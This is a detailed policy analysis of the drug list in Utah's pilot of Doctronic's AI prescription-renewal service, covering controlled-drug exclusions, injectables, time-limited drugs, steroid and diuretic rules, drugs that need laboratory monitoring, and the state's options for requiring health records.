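The DEA no longer accepts the theory that acetaminophen deters people from abusing butalbital. In 2022 it proposed to end the exemption for every butalbital product, because people were abusing the pills despite the risk of liver damage from large doses of acetaminophen. It had also found that online pharmacies were promoting the exempt pills after the Ryan Haight Act restricted their sales of controlled drugs.

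As further evidence, the agency counted 3,122 forensic laboratory reports of butalbital between 2010 and 2020. Where the laboratories identified a second ingredient, it was acetaminophen far more often than aspirin. However, the annual number of reports fell from 402 to 105 over the period, and the acetaminophen version may have turned up more often simply because doctors prescribed more of it. Both points weaken the evidence, but it still shows that adding acetaminophen doesn't prevent all abuse.

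The broader proposal has not taken effect. In May 2026 the DEA proposed a much smaller change, ending the exemption for 160 of the 189 listed butalbital products because nobody sells them anymore. It issued its final determination on inactive products on October 9. The products still on the market therefore appear to remain exempt.

Utah's law is stricter. Its Schedule III covers anything containing "any quantity" of a barbituric acid derivative, unless the law specifically exempts it. In its 2022 proposal, the DEA counted Utah among at least 15 states that apply Schedule III controls to the exempt pills. Iowa also put Fioricet in Schedule III in 2019 to end the difference in scheduling between butalbital products, according to the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Regulatory Update for Products Containing Butalbital*.

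The butalbital pill was therefore very likely a controlled substance in Utah when the state signed the contract. The contract excludes controlled substances in one attachment but lists this pill in another. The drafters may have checked only its federal status. Removing the pill from the formulary resolved the contradiction, but it is unclear whether the AI had already renewed it for anyone, or whether the software's hard stops treated it as a controlled drug.

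#### Carisoprodol and cyclobenzaprine

Doctors prescribe the muscle relaxants carisoprodol and cyclobenzaprine for painful spasms, often in the back. The body converts part of a dose of carisoprodol into meprobamate, an old tranquilizer that can cause dependence. Carisoprodol and meprobamate are both Schedule IV drugs under federal and Utah law. Cyclobenzaprine is chemically similar to older antidepressants and isn't a controlled substance under either law.

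Here the formulary follows the rule exactly. A patient can renew cyclobenzaprine but not carisoprodol, even though both treat the same complaint and cause drowsiness. Cyclobenzaprine still isn't a good candidate for repeated renewals, since doctors normally prescribe it for only a few weeks.

#### Gabapentin and pregabalin

Gabapentin and pregabalin are closely related drugs for nerve pain and seizures. Some people misuse them, often with opioids, and the combination can dangerously slow breathing. Pregabalin is in federal Schedule V. Utah's schedules don't name it, but it is controlled in Utah because the state's definition of a controlled substance includes every drug in the federal schedules. The federal government doesn't control gabapentin, but Utah lists it in Schedule V.

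Both are therefore controlled in Utah, which is enough to explain their absence from the formulary. Based on the federal schedules alone, a reader would expect to find gabapentin there, because it is one of the most commonly prescribed drugs in the country and Doctronic built its list around common prescriptions.

The inclusion of butalbital also casts doubt on this explanation, because if the drafters left out gabapentin because of Utah's schedules, they should have left out the butalbital pill too. They may have noticed gabapentin because Utah's law names it, whereas the law covers butalbital only through a chemical category. Or they may have had a medical reason, since doctors need to lower the dose of gabapentin when a patient's kidneys are failing.

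### Drugs that people misuse but the law doesn't control

A drug's legal status is only a rough guide to whether people misuse it. The state's AI Office promises on its status page that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances", which is a broader category than scheduled drugs. Doctronic's aim of choosing drugs with low abuse potential also goes beyond excluding controlled ones.

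A few drugs on the formulary don't fit these broader descriptions well. Loperamide, the diarrhea remedy, is an opioid. At normal doses it acts almost entirely on the gut, but some people take very large doses to get high or ease opioid withdrawal, and those doses can cause fatal heart rhythms. The formulary also includes a cough syrup with dextromethorphan, which causes hallucinations in large doses, and pseudoephedrine, which illegal laboratories use to make methamphetamine. Federal law regulates pseudoephedrine as a chemical ingredient, not as a controlled substance.

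The pilot probably adds little to the risk that people will misuse loperamide, dextromethorphan or pseudoephedrine. People can already buy the first two without a prescription, and pharmacies sell pseudoephedrine from behind the counter in limited amounts. Buying them this way is easier than uploading identification and a prescription label to Doctronic.

A drug already on the formulary could also become controlled during the pilot. The contract requires Doctronic to follow any change in the law, but it doesn't provide for automatic removal from Schedule C, so the company or the state would have to notice the change and update the list.

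## Injectables and drugs meant for short use

Doctronic's formulary page lists injectables and short-course antibiotics as excluded categories, and the FAQ for its renewal program groups both with "higher-risk medications". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reports in its May memorandum that the formulary explicitly excludes them.

The signed contract has no rule against renewing injectables or drugs meant for short use. It excludes insulin and amoxicillin only because Schedule C doesn't list them. The state could add either drug by amending the list. The Ryan Haight Act wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only controlled drugs and neither insulin nor amoxicillin is controlled.

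### What patients lose

Insulin is the most serious exclusion, because people with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within a day or two of running out. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill, but only if the prescription is on file at their pharmacy.

The exclusion also covers injected GLP-1 drugs, which millions of Americans take for diabetes or weight loss. These drugs imitate a gut hormone that triggers insulin release after a meal, slows stomach emptying and reduces appetite. The best known are semaglutide (Ozempic for diabetes, Wegovy for weight loss) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound), which also imitates a second gut hormone.

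The less-discussed exclusions include injections that prevent migraines or treat rheumatoid arthritis, and the epinephrine pens that people with severe allergies carry. The pens look like good candidates for automated renewal, because most patients replace them only when they expire.

### Why Doctronic left injectables out

Fortune reported at launch that the pilot excluded injectables for safety reasons. Seven months into the pilot, Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company "took all injectables off" as a conscious safety decision, which suggests an early draft of the list included some. Pavelle named diabetes drugs and GLP-1s as candidates for later addition, but gave no date and no test the system would have to pass first. In November, Nonalgorithmic still put the list at about 190 medicines, so no large expansion had happened by then.

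Doctronic hasn't explained which dangers it had in mind. Injection adds several, and they are much greater for insulin than for most other drugs.

The first is taking the wrong dose. Many people who use insulin change the dose from meal to meal, so the pharmacy label may give only a daily maximum or tell them to follow their doctor's instructions. The AI reads the dose from a photograph of that label, which in these cases wouldn't show how much the patient takes. Insulin also comes in several strengths, from 100 to 500 units per milliliter, and a patient who draws the 500-unit strength into a syringe marked for the 100-unit strength can take five times the intended dose. Pens that measure the dose prevent most such mistakes, but patients who use vials have to measure it themselves. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that some patients who drew up semaglutide from vials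 made by compounding pharmacies had taken five to 20 times the intended amount.

Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough within hours to cause confusion, seizures or death. The glimepiride and glipizide tablets on the formulary carry the same risk. GLP-1 drugs seldom cause low blood sugar on their own, but the risk rises when a patient also takes one of those tablets. Excluding injectables doesn't keep that combination out of the pilot, because someone who injects semaglutide and takes glipizide can still ask the AI to renew the glipizide.

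Poor injection technique can also change how much of a drug reaches the blood. People who inject insulin in the same spot for years often develop fatty lumps that absorb it unevenly. If they switch to healthy skin without lowering the dose, their blood sugar can drop. A nurse can feel the lumps and watch the patient inject. Doctronic's AI asks about the route but has no required question about technique. The AI Office concedes in its memorandum that a text-based exchange can't directly reproduce what a clinician learns by observing a patient.

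GLP-1 drugs raise a different problem, because patients start on a low dose and increase it in steps. Ozempic's starting dose, which patients take for the first four weeks, is too low to control blood sugar. The AI can't change a dose, so it could only repeat the starting dose or escalate the case. But the case for exclusion is fairly weak for someone who has taken the same weekly dose for a year, and Pavelle's plan to add GLP-1s later seems reasonable. Adding insulin on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

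### GLP-1 drugs in tablet form

Semaglutide also comes as a daily tablet for type 2 diabetes, Rybelsus, which the FDA approved in 2019, six years before the parties signed the contract. Schedule C doesn't list Rybelsus, even though it isn't an injectable.

A semaglutide tablet for weight loss and orforglipron (Foundayo), another daily GLP-1 pill, are also missing because they reached the market after the signing. Patients can get these drugs online from human prescribers. Gerlach (2026), in *Lilly–Hims & Hers GLP-1 Deal Tests Whether Convenience Can Deliver Continuity*, reported that the telehealth company Hims & Hers had agreed to offer Zepbound and Foundayo at the manufacturer's self-pay prices. A licensed provider decides whether each patient should have the drug.

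Doctronic may have treated GLP-1 drugs as a single group and left out the tablets along with the pens, or it may have judged that too few people in Utah take Rybelsus. The company could ask the state to add the tablets and still exclude injectables.

### Listed drugs that also come as injections

Many drugs on the formulary come in both injected and non-injected forms, and Schedule C seldom specifies which one it means. Three of them are injected often enough that they can be used to check whether the schedule follows the exclusion of injectables.

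Doctronic's page lists **medroxyprogesterone** under two brand names. Provera is a tablet for missed periods and abnormal bleeding, and Depo-Provera is a contraceptive injection that patients usually get at a clinic every three months. The page therefore names an injectable even though it says injectables are excluded. Depo-Provera can also thin the bones, and its label advises against using it for more than two years unless other methods are unsuitable, which complicates repeated renewal.

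**Vitamin B12.** The listed uses are B12 deficiency and pernicious anemia, a disease in which the stomach stops making a protein the body needs to absorb the vitamin. Doctors have traditionally treated it with monthly injections, although large oral doses also work for many patients. Anyone can buy the tablets without a prescription, so patients who inject B12 have the most reason to request a renewal. An unnecessary injection does little harm, so a rule that excluded drugs based on risk alone would probably not exclude B12.

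**Triamcinolone** is a steroid that comes as a skin cream, a nasal spray and an injection for joints or muscles. Doctronic gives the brand as Kenalog, which doctors mostly associate with the injection. A mistaken renewal of the injection is unlikely, because clinicians normally give it from their own supply, so the patient would have no pharmacy label to photograph.

The AI has to confirm a drug's route before renewing it, so Doctronic could enforce its exclusion by having the software refuse when a patient answers "injection". The company hasn't published how its software handles that answer. Renewing Depo-Provera would contradict Doctronic's public statements, but it may not breach the contract, which lists medroxyprogesterone without limiting its form.

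### Why antibiotics don't suit renewal

A doctor who prescribes a week of antibiotics expects them to clear the infection, after which the patient needs no more. If symptoms persist or return, the first prescription may have been the wrong choice. The bacteria may resist that antibiotic, or the patient may have a virus, which antibiotics don't affect. Burning urination, for instance, can come from a bladder infection, a sexually transmitted infection or a kidney stone, so the patient needs a new diagnosis, and often a urine test, before anyone can choose the next drug.

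Repeating a course of antibiotics can also do harm. Antibiotics kill harmless gut bacteria, which can let *Clostridioides difficile* multiply and cause severe diarrhea. Each unnecessary course also favors resistant bacteria, which can spread to other people.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every antibiotic prescription. Some people take doxycycline for months for acne, or a small daily dose of nitrofurantoin to prevent repeated bladder infections. These longer treatments are also ineligible because Schedule C lists no antibiotics. Doctronic's wording could suggest otherwise, since it excludes only short courses.

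### "Maintenance" drugs with time limits

The AI Office's memorandum describes the formulary as about 190 "commonly prescribed maintenance medications", and Doctronic's page uses the same term. The term fits lisinopril and levothyroxine well. It doesn't fit several other drugs on the list, whose US labels recommend only brief use:

| Drug | Listed use | Time limit on the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
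| Phenazopyridine | Urinary pain | 2 days, when taken with an antibiotic for a urinary infection |
| Ketorolac | Pain and inflammation | 5 days, counting tablets and injections together |
| Clobetasol | Inflammatory skin conditions | 2 weeks in a row |
| Cyclobenzaprine | Muscle spasm | 2 or 3 weeks |
| Metoclopramide | Nausea, slow stomach emptying, acid reflux | 12 weeks |

Even the AI's shortest renewal, 30 days, is six times the limit for ketorolac and 15 times the limit for phenazopyridine.

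Ketorolac is the clearest mismatch. It relieves pain about as well as some opioids, but it can cause stomach bleeding and kidney damage. Its five-day limit appears in a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Doctors are supposed to prescribe the tablets only to continue treatment that began with an injection. A patient who still has severe pain after five days needs a different drug or an explanation for the pain.

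Doctronic is supposed to cap renewals according to the accepted standard of care for each drug. For ketorolac tablets, that cap should be zero. Listing the drug as renewable therefore serves no purpose if the AI follows clinical guidelines, because it will escalate or refuse every request. If it does approve one, the patient could get a dangerous supply.

Metoclopramide is limited to 12 weeks because it can cause tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that often affect the face and tongue. The disorder may be permanent, and the risk grows with the length of treatment and the total dose. A single 90-day renewal exceeds the limit, even without counting what the patient has already taken. Early signs can be slight, and relatives may notice them before the patient does. A doctor might see the patient's lips moving in person or on video, but the AI has to ask the patient about symptoms.

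Some patients with slow stomach emptying take metoclopramide beyond the label's limit because they have few alternatives. Doctors may lawfully prescribe it this way when they think the benefit justifies the risk, but they should revisit that decision with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board raised a similar point in objecting to the pilot. It argued that each refill requires reassessment, and that without it, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

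The limits on cyclobenzaprine and phenazopyridine have more to do with a lack of proven benefit from longer use. Studies haven't shown that cyclobenzaprine keeps working after two or three weeks, and most muscle spasms have eased by then. Some people keep a bottle for occasional use, so a 30-day supply doesn't always mean 30 days of treatment. Phenazopyridine numbs the urinary tract but doesn't treat infection. There is no good evidence that it adds any benefit beyond the antibiotic alone after two days of suitable antibiotic treatment, and continued relief can hide an infection the antibiotic hasn't cured.

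The formulary's two prescription cough remedies are benzonatate capsules and a syrup with dextromethorphan. Benzonatate's label doesn't limit use to a set number of days, but nonprescription dextromethorphan products carry a warning to see a doctor if a cough lasts more than a week. A cough that lasts long enough to need a 30-day renewal needs a diagnosis, because it might come from asthma, acid reflux or another medicine. Lisinopril and the other ACE inhibitors on the formulary cause a dry cough in some patients, so the AI could in principle renew both a blood pressure tablet and the capsules that suppress the cough it causes. A careful review of side effects and other medicines should catch this.

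A time limit doesn't always make a drug unsuitable for renewal. Omeprazole's label recommends four to eight weeks for many uses, but some patients with severe reflux have good reason to take it for years. The limits on ketorolac and metoclopramide deserve more weight because they prevent serious harm.

Duration is also one of the easier things for the AI to check. The dispensing record lists the dates of earlier supplies, so software could block a second month of cyclobenzaprine. Doctronic hasn't published any such limits. In Phase One, the reviewing physician should catch a bad renewal. In the later phases, the pharmacist would be the last person to see the prescription before the patient gets the drug.

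### The proposed rules for steroids

The AI Office directly addressed short-term use for only one group of drugs, corticosteroids, usually called steroids. They mimic the hormone cortisol and reduce inflammation. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about them, and in May the office proposed two rules for them, along with rules for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

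The first would bar the AI from renewing a short taper on its own. In a taper, the patient starts on a high dose and reduces it over several days. The best-known example is the methylprednisolone dose pack, 21 tablets that patients take over six days for problems such as a severe rash. Renewing a finished pack would put the patient back on the highest dose. Under the proposal, each course would need its own active prescription, so a clinician would have to decide whether a new flare-up calls for more steroids.

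The second rule is for people who take prednisone long term. They would have to see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that, and the physician would have to document three risks:

- **Blood sugar.** Steroids make the liver release more sugar and make the body respond less to insulin. They can cause diabetes or make it worse.
- **Bone loss.** Steroids slow the formation of new bone. The risk of a fracture rises within the first few months.
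- **Adrenal suppression.** The adrenal glands make less cortisol while a patient takes a steroid, and after several weeks they may need months to recover. A patient who stops suddenly can become weak and dizzy, and in severe cases can go into shock.

Adrenal suppression makes it risky for the AI either to approve or to refuse a prednisone renewal. Repeated approvals prolong the harm to bones and blood sugar, while a patient who is refused and runs out may not have enough cortisol. A physician should therefore call promptly when a patient misses a visit, but the office's proposal doesn't include that step.

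The office's proposal also doesn't specify whether day 60 counts from the first dose of prednisone or from the first AI renewal, which matters for someone who has already taken it for years. A 90-day first renewal would last well past the visit, so Doctronic would presumably have to start with 30 or 60 days.

It is also unclear which steroids the rules cover. The office gives methylprednisolone and prednisone as examples, but the formulary also includes dexamethasone, prednisolone and hydrocortisone. Some people take hydrocortisone tablets for life because their adrenal glands don't work, and for them an interruption is far more dangerous than a renewal. The proposal doesn't mention clobetasol, a strong steroid for the skin. Its use is limited to two weeks partly because it too can suppress the adrenal glands if patients use a lot of it.

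The dispensing record may also understate how much steroid a patient has had. A triamcinolone injection that a clinic gives from its own stock doesn't pass through a pharmacy, so it wouldn't normally appear in the record. The AI would have this information only if the patient mentioned it.

It is unclear whether the steroid rules have taken effect. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Zachary Boyd, the AI Office's director, went over changes to the pilots on May 21, but give no details about drugs. The State of Utah's slides for the Board list "clarification of process on certain drugs" among the improvements, without naming them. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several medications had come off the list in response to safety concerns, but the state has publicly confirmed only the removal of butalbital and flecainide. Ketorolac and metoclopramide were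 still on Doctronic's page in June, and the AI Office has proposed no special rules for either.

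## Drugs that need regular blood tests

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memorandum that the formulary explicitly excludes drugs "requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The office's case for letting the AI work without patients' health records depends partly on that exclusion. The office cites the pilot's contract, but the contract has no such rule. Doctronic's formulary page doesn't list the need for blood tests as a reason for exclusion either, although it also excludes "certain other medication categories".

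The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract suggests that at least one listed drug calls for laboratory tests, because it requires the AI to ask about them.

### What "routine laboratory monitoring" could mean

The office doesn't define the phrase, and doctors order blood tests during treatment for different reasons. For a few drugs, such as the older blood thinner warfarin, they need the result to choose the dose. The right warfarin dose varies widely between people and changes with diet and other medicines, so a patient who stops testing can end up in danger without feeling anything. For many more drugs, the dose stays the same for years, and the doctor tests occasionally to check the kidneys, liver and blood salts.

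The exclusion could be defined narrowly, to cover only drugs whose dose depends on test results, or broadly, to cover every drug for which the label or a clinical guideline advises periodic tests.

The broad definition is closer to ordinary medical usage. For years the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, scored them on how many long-term users of certain drugs had had a potassium test and a kidney test in the past year. The drugs were digoxin, ACE inhibitors, angiotensin receptor blockers and diuretics. Digoxin isn't on Doctronic's list, but 19 of the list's entries contain at least one drug from the other three groups.

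### Closely monitored drugs missing from the list

Schedule C leaves out several drugs that are well known for needing close monitoring:

- **Warfarin.** Doctors measure how quickly the blood clots, often every few weeks. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form.
- **Lithium**, for bipolar disorder. It becomes toxic at a blood level only slightly above the level at which it works. Doctors also check the kidneys and thyroid, because lithium can damage both.
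- **Digoxin**, for heart failure and irregular heartbeat. It builds up in the body when the kidneys weaken, and low potassium makes it more dangerous.
- **Methotrexate**, for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. It can injure the liver and stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, so patients need blood counts and liver tests every two or three months.
- **Carbamazepine, phenytoin and valproate**, for epilepsy. Doctors may measure the amount of drug in the blood, and they watch for harm to the liver or blood cells.

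Clozapine, an antipsychotic that can severely lower white blood cell counts, is also absent. So is amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid and liver.

These absences fit the office's claim if it meant the narrow definition, but they would also fit a rule against drugs that can do serious harm. Some of these drugs may also be too uncommon for a list of popular prescriptions. Schedule C has no epilepsy drugs, not even levetiracetam, which seldom needs routine blood tests. There must be another reason for leaving it out, perhaps the danger of a seizure if a renewal goes wrong.

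Levothyroxine is on the list but doesn't fit even the narrow definition. Doctors set its dose by blood test because symptoms such as tiredness are too vague to go by, and the FDA treats it as a drug with a small margin between too little and too much. The drafters may have accepted the drug because a wrong dose usually does its harm over months.

### Listed drugs that call for blood tests

The broad definition fails more often. US labels or guidelines advise periodic tests for at least seven common drugs on the list. Most of these tests measure creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing.

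| Drug | Test | Typical interval on a steady dose | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisinopril | Potassium, creatinine | About once a year | High potassium, worsening kidney function |
| Losartan | Potassium, creatinine | About once a year | High potassium, worsening kidney function |
| Spironolactone | Potassium, creatinine | Every 3 to 6 months in heart failure | High potassium, which can stop the heart |
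| Furosemide | Potassium, sodium, creatinine | Every 6 to 12 months | Low potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm; dehydration |
| Metformin | Creatinine | At least once a year | Acid buildup in the blood if the kidneys fail |
| Levothyroxine | Thyroid-stimulating hormone | Every 6 to 12 months | Irregular heartbeat and bone loss from too high a dose |
| Allopurinol | Uric acid, creatinine | About every 6 months | Gout attacks from too low a dose; side effects if the kidneys fail |

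The labels for lisinopril, losartan and furosemide recommend testing "periodically" or use similar wording, so doctors choose the interval. They test more often when a patient is old, has kidney disease or has just changed dose.

The list has 23 entries for drugs that need regular blood tests. Nineteen contain an ACE inhibitor, angiotensin receptor blocker or diuretic, and the other four are metformin, allopurinol and the two thyroid products. Some of these are among the most prescribed drugs in the country, so a strict version of the office's rule would make the pilot much less useful.

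Statin labels used to recommend routine liver tests, but the FDA dropped that advice in 2012 because serious liver injury is rare and the tests didn't predict it well. The five statins on the list would therefore pass under either definition.

The risk from an overdue test also varies by drug. If a patient with gout renews allopurinol on an old uric acid result, the most likely harm is another gout attack. For someone on spironolactone, an overdue potassium test could be fatal. Leaving a drug off the list can also cause problems. Many people who take furosemide, which lowers potassium, also take potassium tablets. Schedule C doesn't include the tablets, so these patients could renew their furosemide through Doctronic but not their potassium.

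### A patient on lisinopril and spironolactone

A 70-year-old man with heart failure might take both lisinopril and spironolactone. Doctors often prescribe them together because each can help patients live longer. Both also make the body retain potassium. Lisinopril reduces the release of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys pass potassium into the urine, and spironolactone blocks the hormone's effect. When the kidneys weaken, they remove even less potassium.

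At his last visit, ten months ago, his creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL and his potassium was 4.6 mmol/L, both normal. Nobody has tested him since, so he doesn't know that his creatinine has risen to 1.9. By the standard formula for his age and sex, his kidneys now filter about half as much blood as before. He also doesn't know that his potassium is 5.9, well above the usual upper limit of about 5.

He asks Doctronic to renew both drugs for 90 days. When asked, he can tell the AI whether he is more breathless, whether his ankles have swollen and whether he has been vomiting, which can dehydrate him and strain the kidneys. He might mention that he has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and raise potassium, so the AI should then refer the case to a physician. But he may not think to mention that he uses a salt substitute, which is often mostly potassium chloride.

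High potassium often causes no symptoms until the heart's rhythm changes, and he could easily blame any tiredness on his heart failure.

The dispensing record shows that he collects both drugs on time and that the doses haven't changed. It might also show a recent course of trimethoprim, an antibiotic that raises potassium, but it wouldn't include ibuprofen he bought off the shelf. If the record contains nothing unusual, he looks like an ideal patient for automatic renewal.

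The AI's best chance of catching the problem is to ask for the date of his last blood test. Ten months without a test is too long for someone on spironolactone, so a system that follows the guidelines should escalate the case even without knowing his potassium level. Asking only whether he has had his tests would be much less useful, because he could honestly say yes and add that his doctor was happy with the results.

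The question about dates wouldn't help if he had been tested two months ago and his kidneys had failed since. Only a new potassium or creatinine result would reveal that. His full health record would include one only if another clinic or hospital had tested him in the meantime. If nobody had told him the result, the record could save his life.

A doctor who saw a potassium of 5.9 would normally stop the spironolactone, at least temporarily, and repeat the test soon. The AI can't change treatment, so it would have to hand the case over. It also shouldn't simply refuse and leave him to run out of both drugs, because his heart failure could get worse. The Utah Medical Licensing Board gave the need to adjust doses safely as one reason refills call for a clinician's judgment, and that objection applies to patients like him.

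Physician review in Phase One might not catch the problem. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot's reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Reviewers can ask for more, and some did, but those who don't ask have no potassium result to check, so they and the AI could agree on a renewal and both be wrong. When the Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot in April, its list of what the AI must assess did not include test results.

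### What a full health record adds

The AI Office accepts that a health record would tell Doctronic much more than the dispensing record. Its examples of what a health record may contain include:

- recent test results, such as creatinine, potassium and other blood salts, thyroid tests and long-term blood sugar;
- diagnoses that the patient might not volunteer, such as new kidney disease;
- allergies and bad reactions, even ones that followed a single dose;
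- hospital and specialist notes, which may show that a doctor stopped a drug or changed its dose;
- a clinician's own worries or plans, including when to test next.

If a cardiologist tells a patient by phone to stop spironolactone, the old prescription can still look active in the pharmacy data the system relies on. A patient who misheard or forgot the instruction might then ask for a renewal.

The office concludes that a decision based on the health record is easier to defend when the question depends on what has changed since the last visit. For the man on lisinopril and spironolactone, it largely does.

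### How often ordinary renewals lack a record

The office next compares the pilot with how Americans usually get their medicines, often from prescribers who have little information. By 2021, about 96% of general hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had adopted certified electronic records, but the systems often fail to exchange data. Emergency doctors may know a patient's medicines only from Surescripts or the patient. Telehealth companies have for years renewed long-term prescriptions without seeing earlier doctors' records.

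Even in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. The office admits that little precise national data exists on how carefully clinicians review each request. It argues that requiring a full record would hold Doctronic to a standard that several conventional services don't meet.

The comparison is reasonable as a point about fairness but weaker as evidence of safety. The office itself cites queue-based approval as a contributor to medication errors, which makes it a poor benchmark for a new system. A hurried clinician in the patient's own practice may not read the record, but can usually open the last potassium result if something seems odd, which Doctronic's AI can't do without access to the record.

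### Emergency refills by pharmacists

The office also relies on Utah's emergency refill rule, which lets pharmacists dispense more of a drug that isn't a controlled substance without the prescriber's approval. They can repeat the quantity last dispensed, so a patient whose last fill was for 90 days could apparently get another 90 days.

Most states have a similar rule, but Arizona and Oklahoma allow such refills only in a declared state of emergency. People often call these rules "Kevin's Law", after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with type 1 diabetes who died in 2014 after he couldn't renew his insulin prescription over the New Year holiday.

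The rule is a good precedent for a single renewal, because it shows that Utah already considers running out of a drug dangerous enough to justify acting on a pharmacy history alone. It is a poorer precedent for repeated renewals. An emergency refill supplies the patient until they can reach a prescriber, and most states require the pharmacist to make a good-faith effort to reach that prescriber first. Doctronic offers renewal as an ordinary service and doesn't have to contact the original prescriber. One extra month without a blood test is a small risk for most people, but the risk grows if each renewal lets the patient put off the test again.

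The office calls these comparisons "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model, partly because emergency doctors can examine the patient.

### The three options

The office considered three ways to handle health records:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | Could a patient decline and still use the AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: requirement | Retrieve the patient's record, or hold a free telehealth appointment and start a new record | No |
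| B: encouragement | Recommend sharing the record or booking a free appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines | Yes |
| C: no change | Nothing new | No need to decline |

Under Options A and B, Doctronic would raise the matter on the patient's first or second visit to its service. It would fetch records through a network that clinics and hospitals use to share them, such as one under TEFCA, the federal framework for sharing health data.

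The office chose Option B. It objected to Option A mainly because that option would shut out people who have no regular doctor, whose doctor isn't on a suitable network or who don't want an appointment. Estimates of the share of American adults without a regular source of primary care range from 9.7% in a federal survey to about 25% in a survey by the health research group KFF. The office cites 22.1% for Utah. These people might also gain the most from an easier way to renew.

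But Option A wouldn't bar those 22.1% from the pilot, because anyone without a usable record could still qualify by agreeing to a free telehealth appointment. The appointment would take some of the patient's time, and Doctronic would have to provide a clinician. How many people Option A would exclude depends on how many would refuse the appointment, which the office doesn't estimate. Option B should produce an estimate, because Doctronic has to ask patients why they decline.

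The office also cites estimates that people not taking their medicines causes about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable health spending. Easier renewals could prevent only some of that, since people also skip drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting prescriptions, including being unable to afford the medicine. The AI can't make a drug cheaper, except when having a prescription means that insurance covers it.

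None of the options guarantees a recent blood test. A retrieved record might contain only old results. A new record that begins with a video call would contain no results unless the clinician orders a test and the patient goes to a laboratory. A rule barring the AI from renewing spironolactone without a potassium result from the past six months would help the man on lisinopril and spironolactone more than Option A would.

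### Whether the list already removes the riskiest drugs

The memorandum is inconsistent about whether the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. The AI Office says it does, and mainly for that reason thinks Option A would be only modestly safer than Option B. If the formulary did exclude those drugs, the case for a requirement would be much weaker.

The office's examples of useful test results mostly involve drugs on the list. It mentions creatinine for metformin and for blood pressure drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, a description that fits lisinopril. It also mentions long-term blood sugar for diabetes treatment and liver tests for statins. A record might also show pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can matter for listed drugs.

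The office also concedes that health records are most informative, and missing information generally matters most, in the care of chronic diseases, where a clinician needs to know whether the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed. It accepts that Doctronic's pilot offers this kind of care. Removing warfarin and lithium doesn't change that, because people take most of the remaining drugs for chronic diseases too.

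When the office first discusses the formulary, it is more careful, saying only that features such as the drug list "partially attenuate" the risk. In its recommendation, however, it treats the riskiest drugs as already excluded. The office also thinks Option A adds little because a physician reviews every renewal in Phase One. That review is temporary, and a record would matter more in the later phases.

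A better argument for Option B is that most people on a steady dose of lisinopril or levothyroxine have normal or only slightly abnormal results from year to year. Renewing their drugs for 90 days between annual tests does little harm, while running out of a blood pressure drug can do a lot. On this view, the office could admit that many listed drugs need blood tests and still let the AI renew them, as long as it tracks when each test is due. The office would then need stricter rules for patients with kidney disease and for combinations such as lisinopril with spironolactone, but it has proposed none for either.

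### The chlorthalidone rule

The AI Office proposed a specific blood test rule for only one diuretic, chlorthalidone. This long-acting tablet for high blood pressure can lower potassium and sodium. Low potassium can cause weakness and abnormal heart rhythms, and low sodium can cause confusion, falls and seizures, especially in older people.

Under the rule, Doctronic would need a basic metabolic panel on file within 30 days of the first refill. This common blood test measures potassium, sodium, creatinine, blood sugar and a few other substances. At day 90, the patient would have to see a physician, who would check their blood salts and blood pressure again.

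The 30-day limit is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI needs a result no more than 30 days old before it renews the drug, or that the result can arrive up to 30 days afterwards. On the second reading, a patient could take a month's supply before anyone sees a potassium level. The office also doesn't specify who should order the chlorthalidone test or how the result should reach Doctronic. It was clearer about blood thinners, making current test results a condition of releasing the drug.

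The rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that the list excludes drugs needing laboratory monitoring, because it requires a blood panel before or soon after the first renewal and another check of blood salts at day 90.

It is also odd that the rule covers only chlorthalidone. Hydrochlorothiazide, a close relative with similar effects on potassium and sodium, is on the list alone and in three combination pills. Furosemide and torsemide are often stronger diuretics. Spironolactone can instead raise potassium too high, and it needs at least as much testing. The office probably singled out chlorthalidone because it was responding to board members' comments about particular drugs. Reviewing every listed drug that affects blood salts would have produced more rules.

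### Whether the state adopted these conditions

The state has probably adopted some form of Option B. Its undated slides for the Medical Board list "Improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot. The slides don't describe these requirements, which could be weaker or stronger than the ones in the memorandum.

It is less clear whether the chlorthalidone rule is in force. The slides don't mention blood tests. The office had proposed the rule alongside removing flecainide, and the state did remove flecainide, so it may well have adopted the rest of the proposal. Doctronic's June list still included chlorthalidone with no blood test condition, but this is weak evidence against adoption because the list doesn't give conditions for any drug.

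## Drugs with a high risk of serious harm

Some drugs can kill or disable a patient after an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose, or an unnoticed change, such as failing kidneys. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit that studies drug errors, calls these drugs high-alert medications. Mistakes may be no more common with them than with other drugs, but the results are much worse.

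A drug's risk of serious harm is separate from its risk of abuse. A single wrong renewal of flecainide, a heart drug that people don't take for pleasure, could stop a patient's heart. Testosterone gel is a controlled substance, but an unneeded month of it would seldom cause lasting harm.

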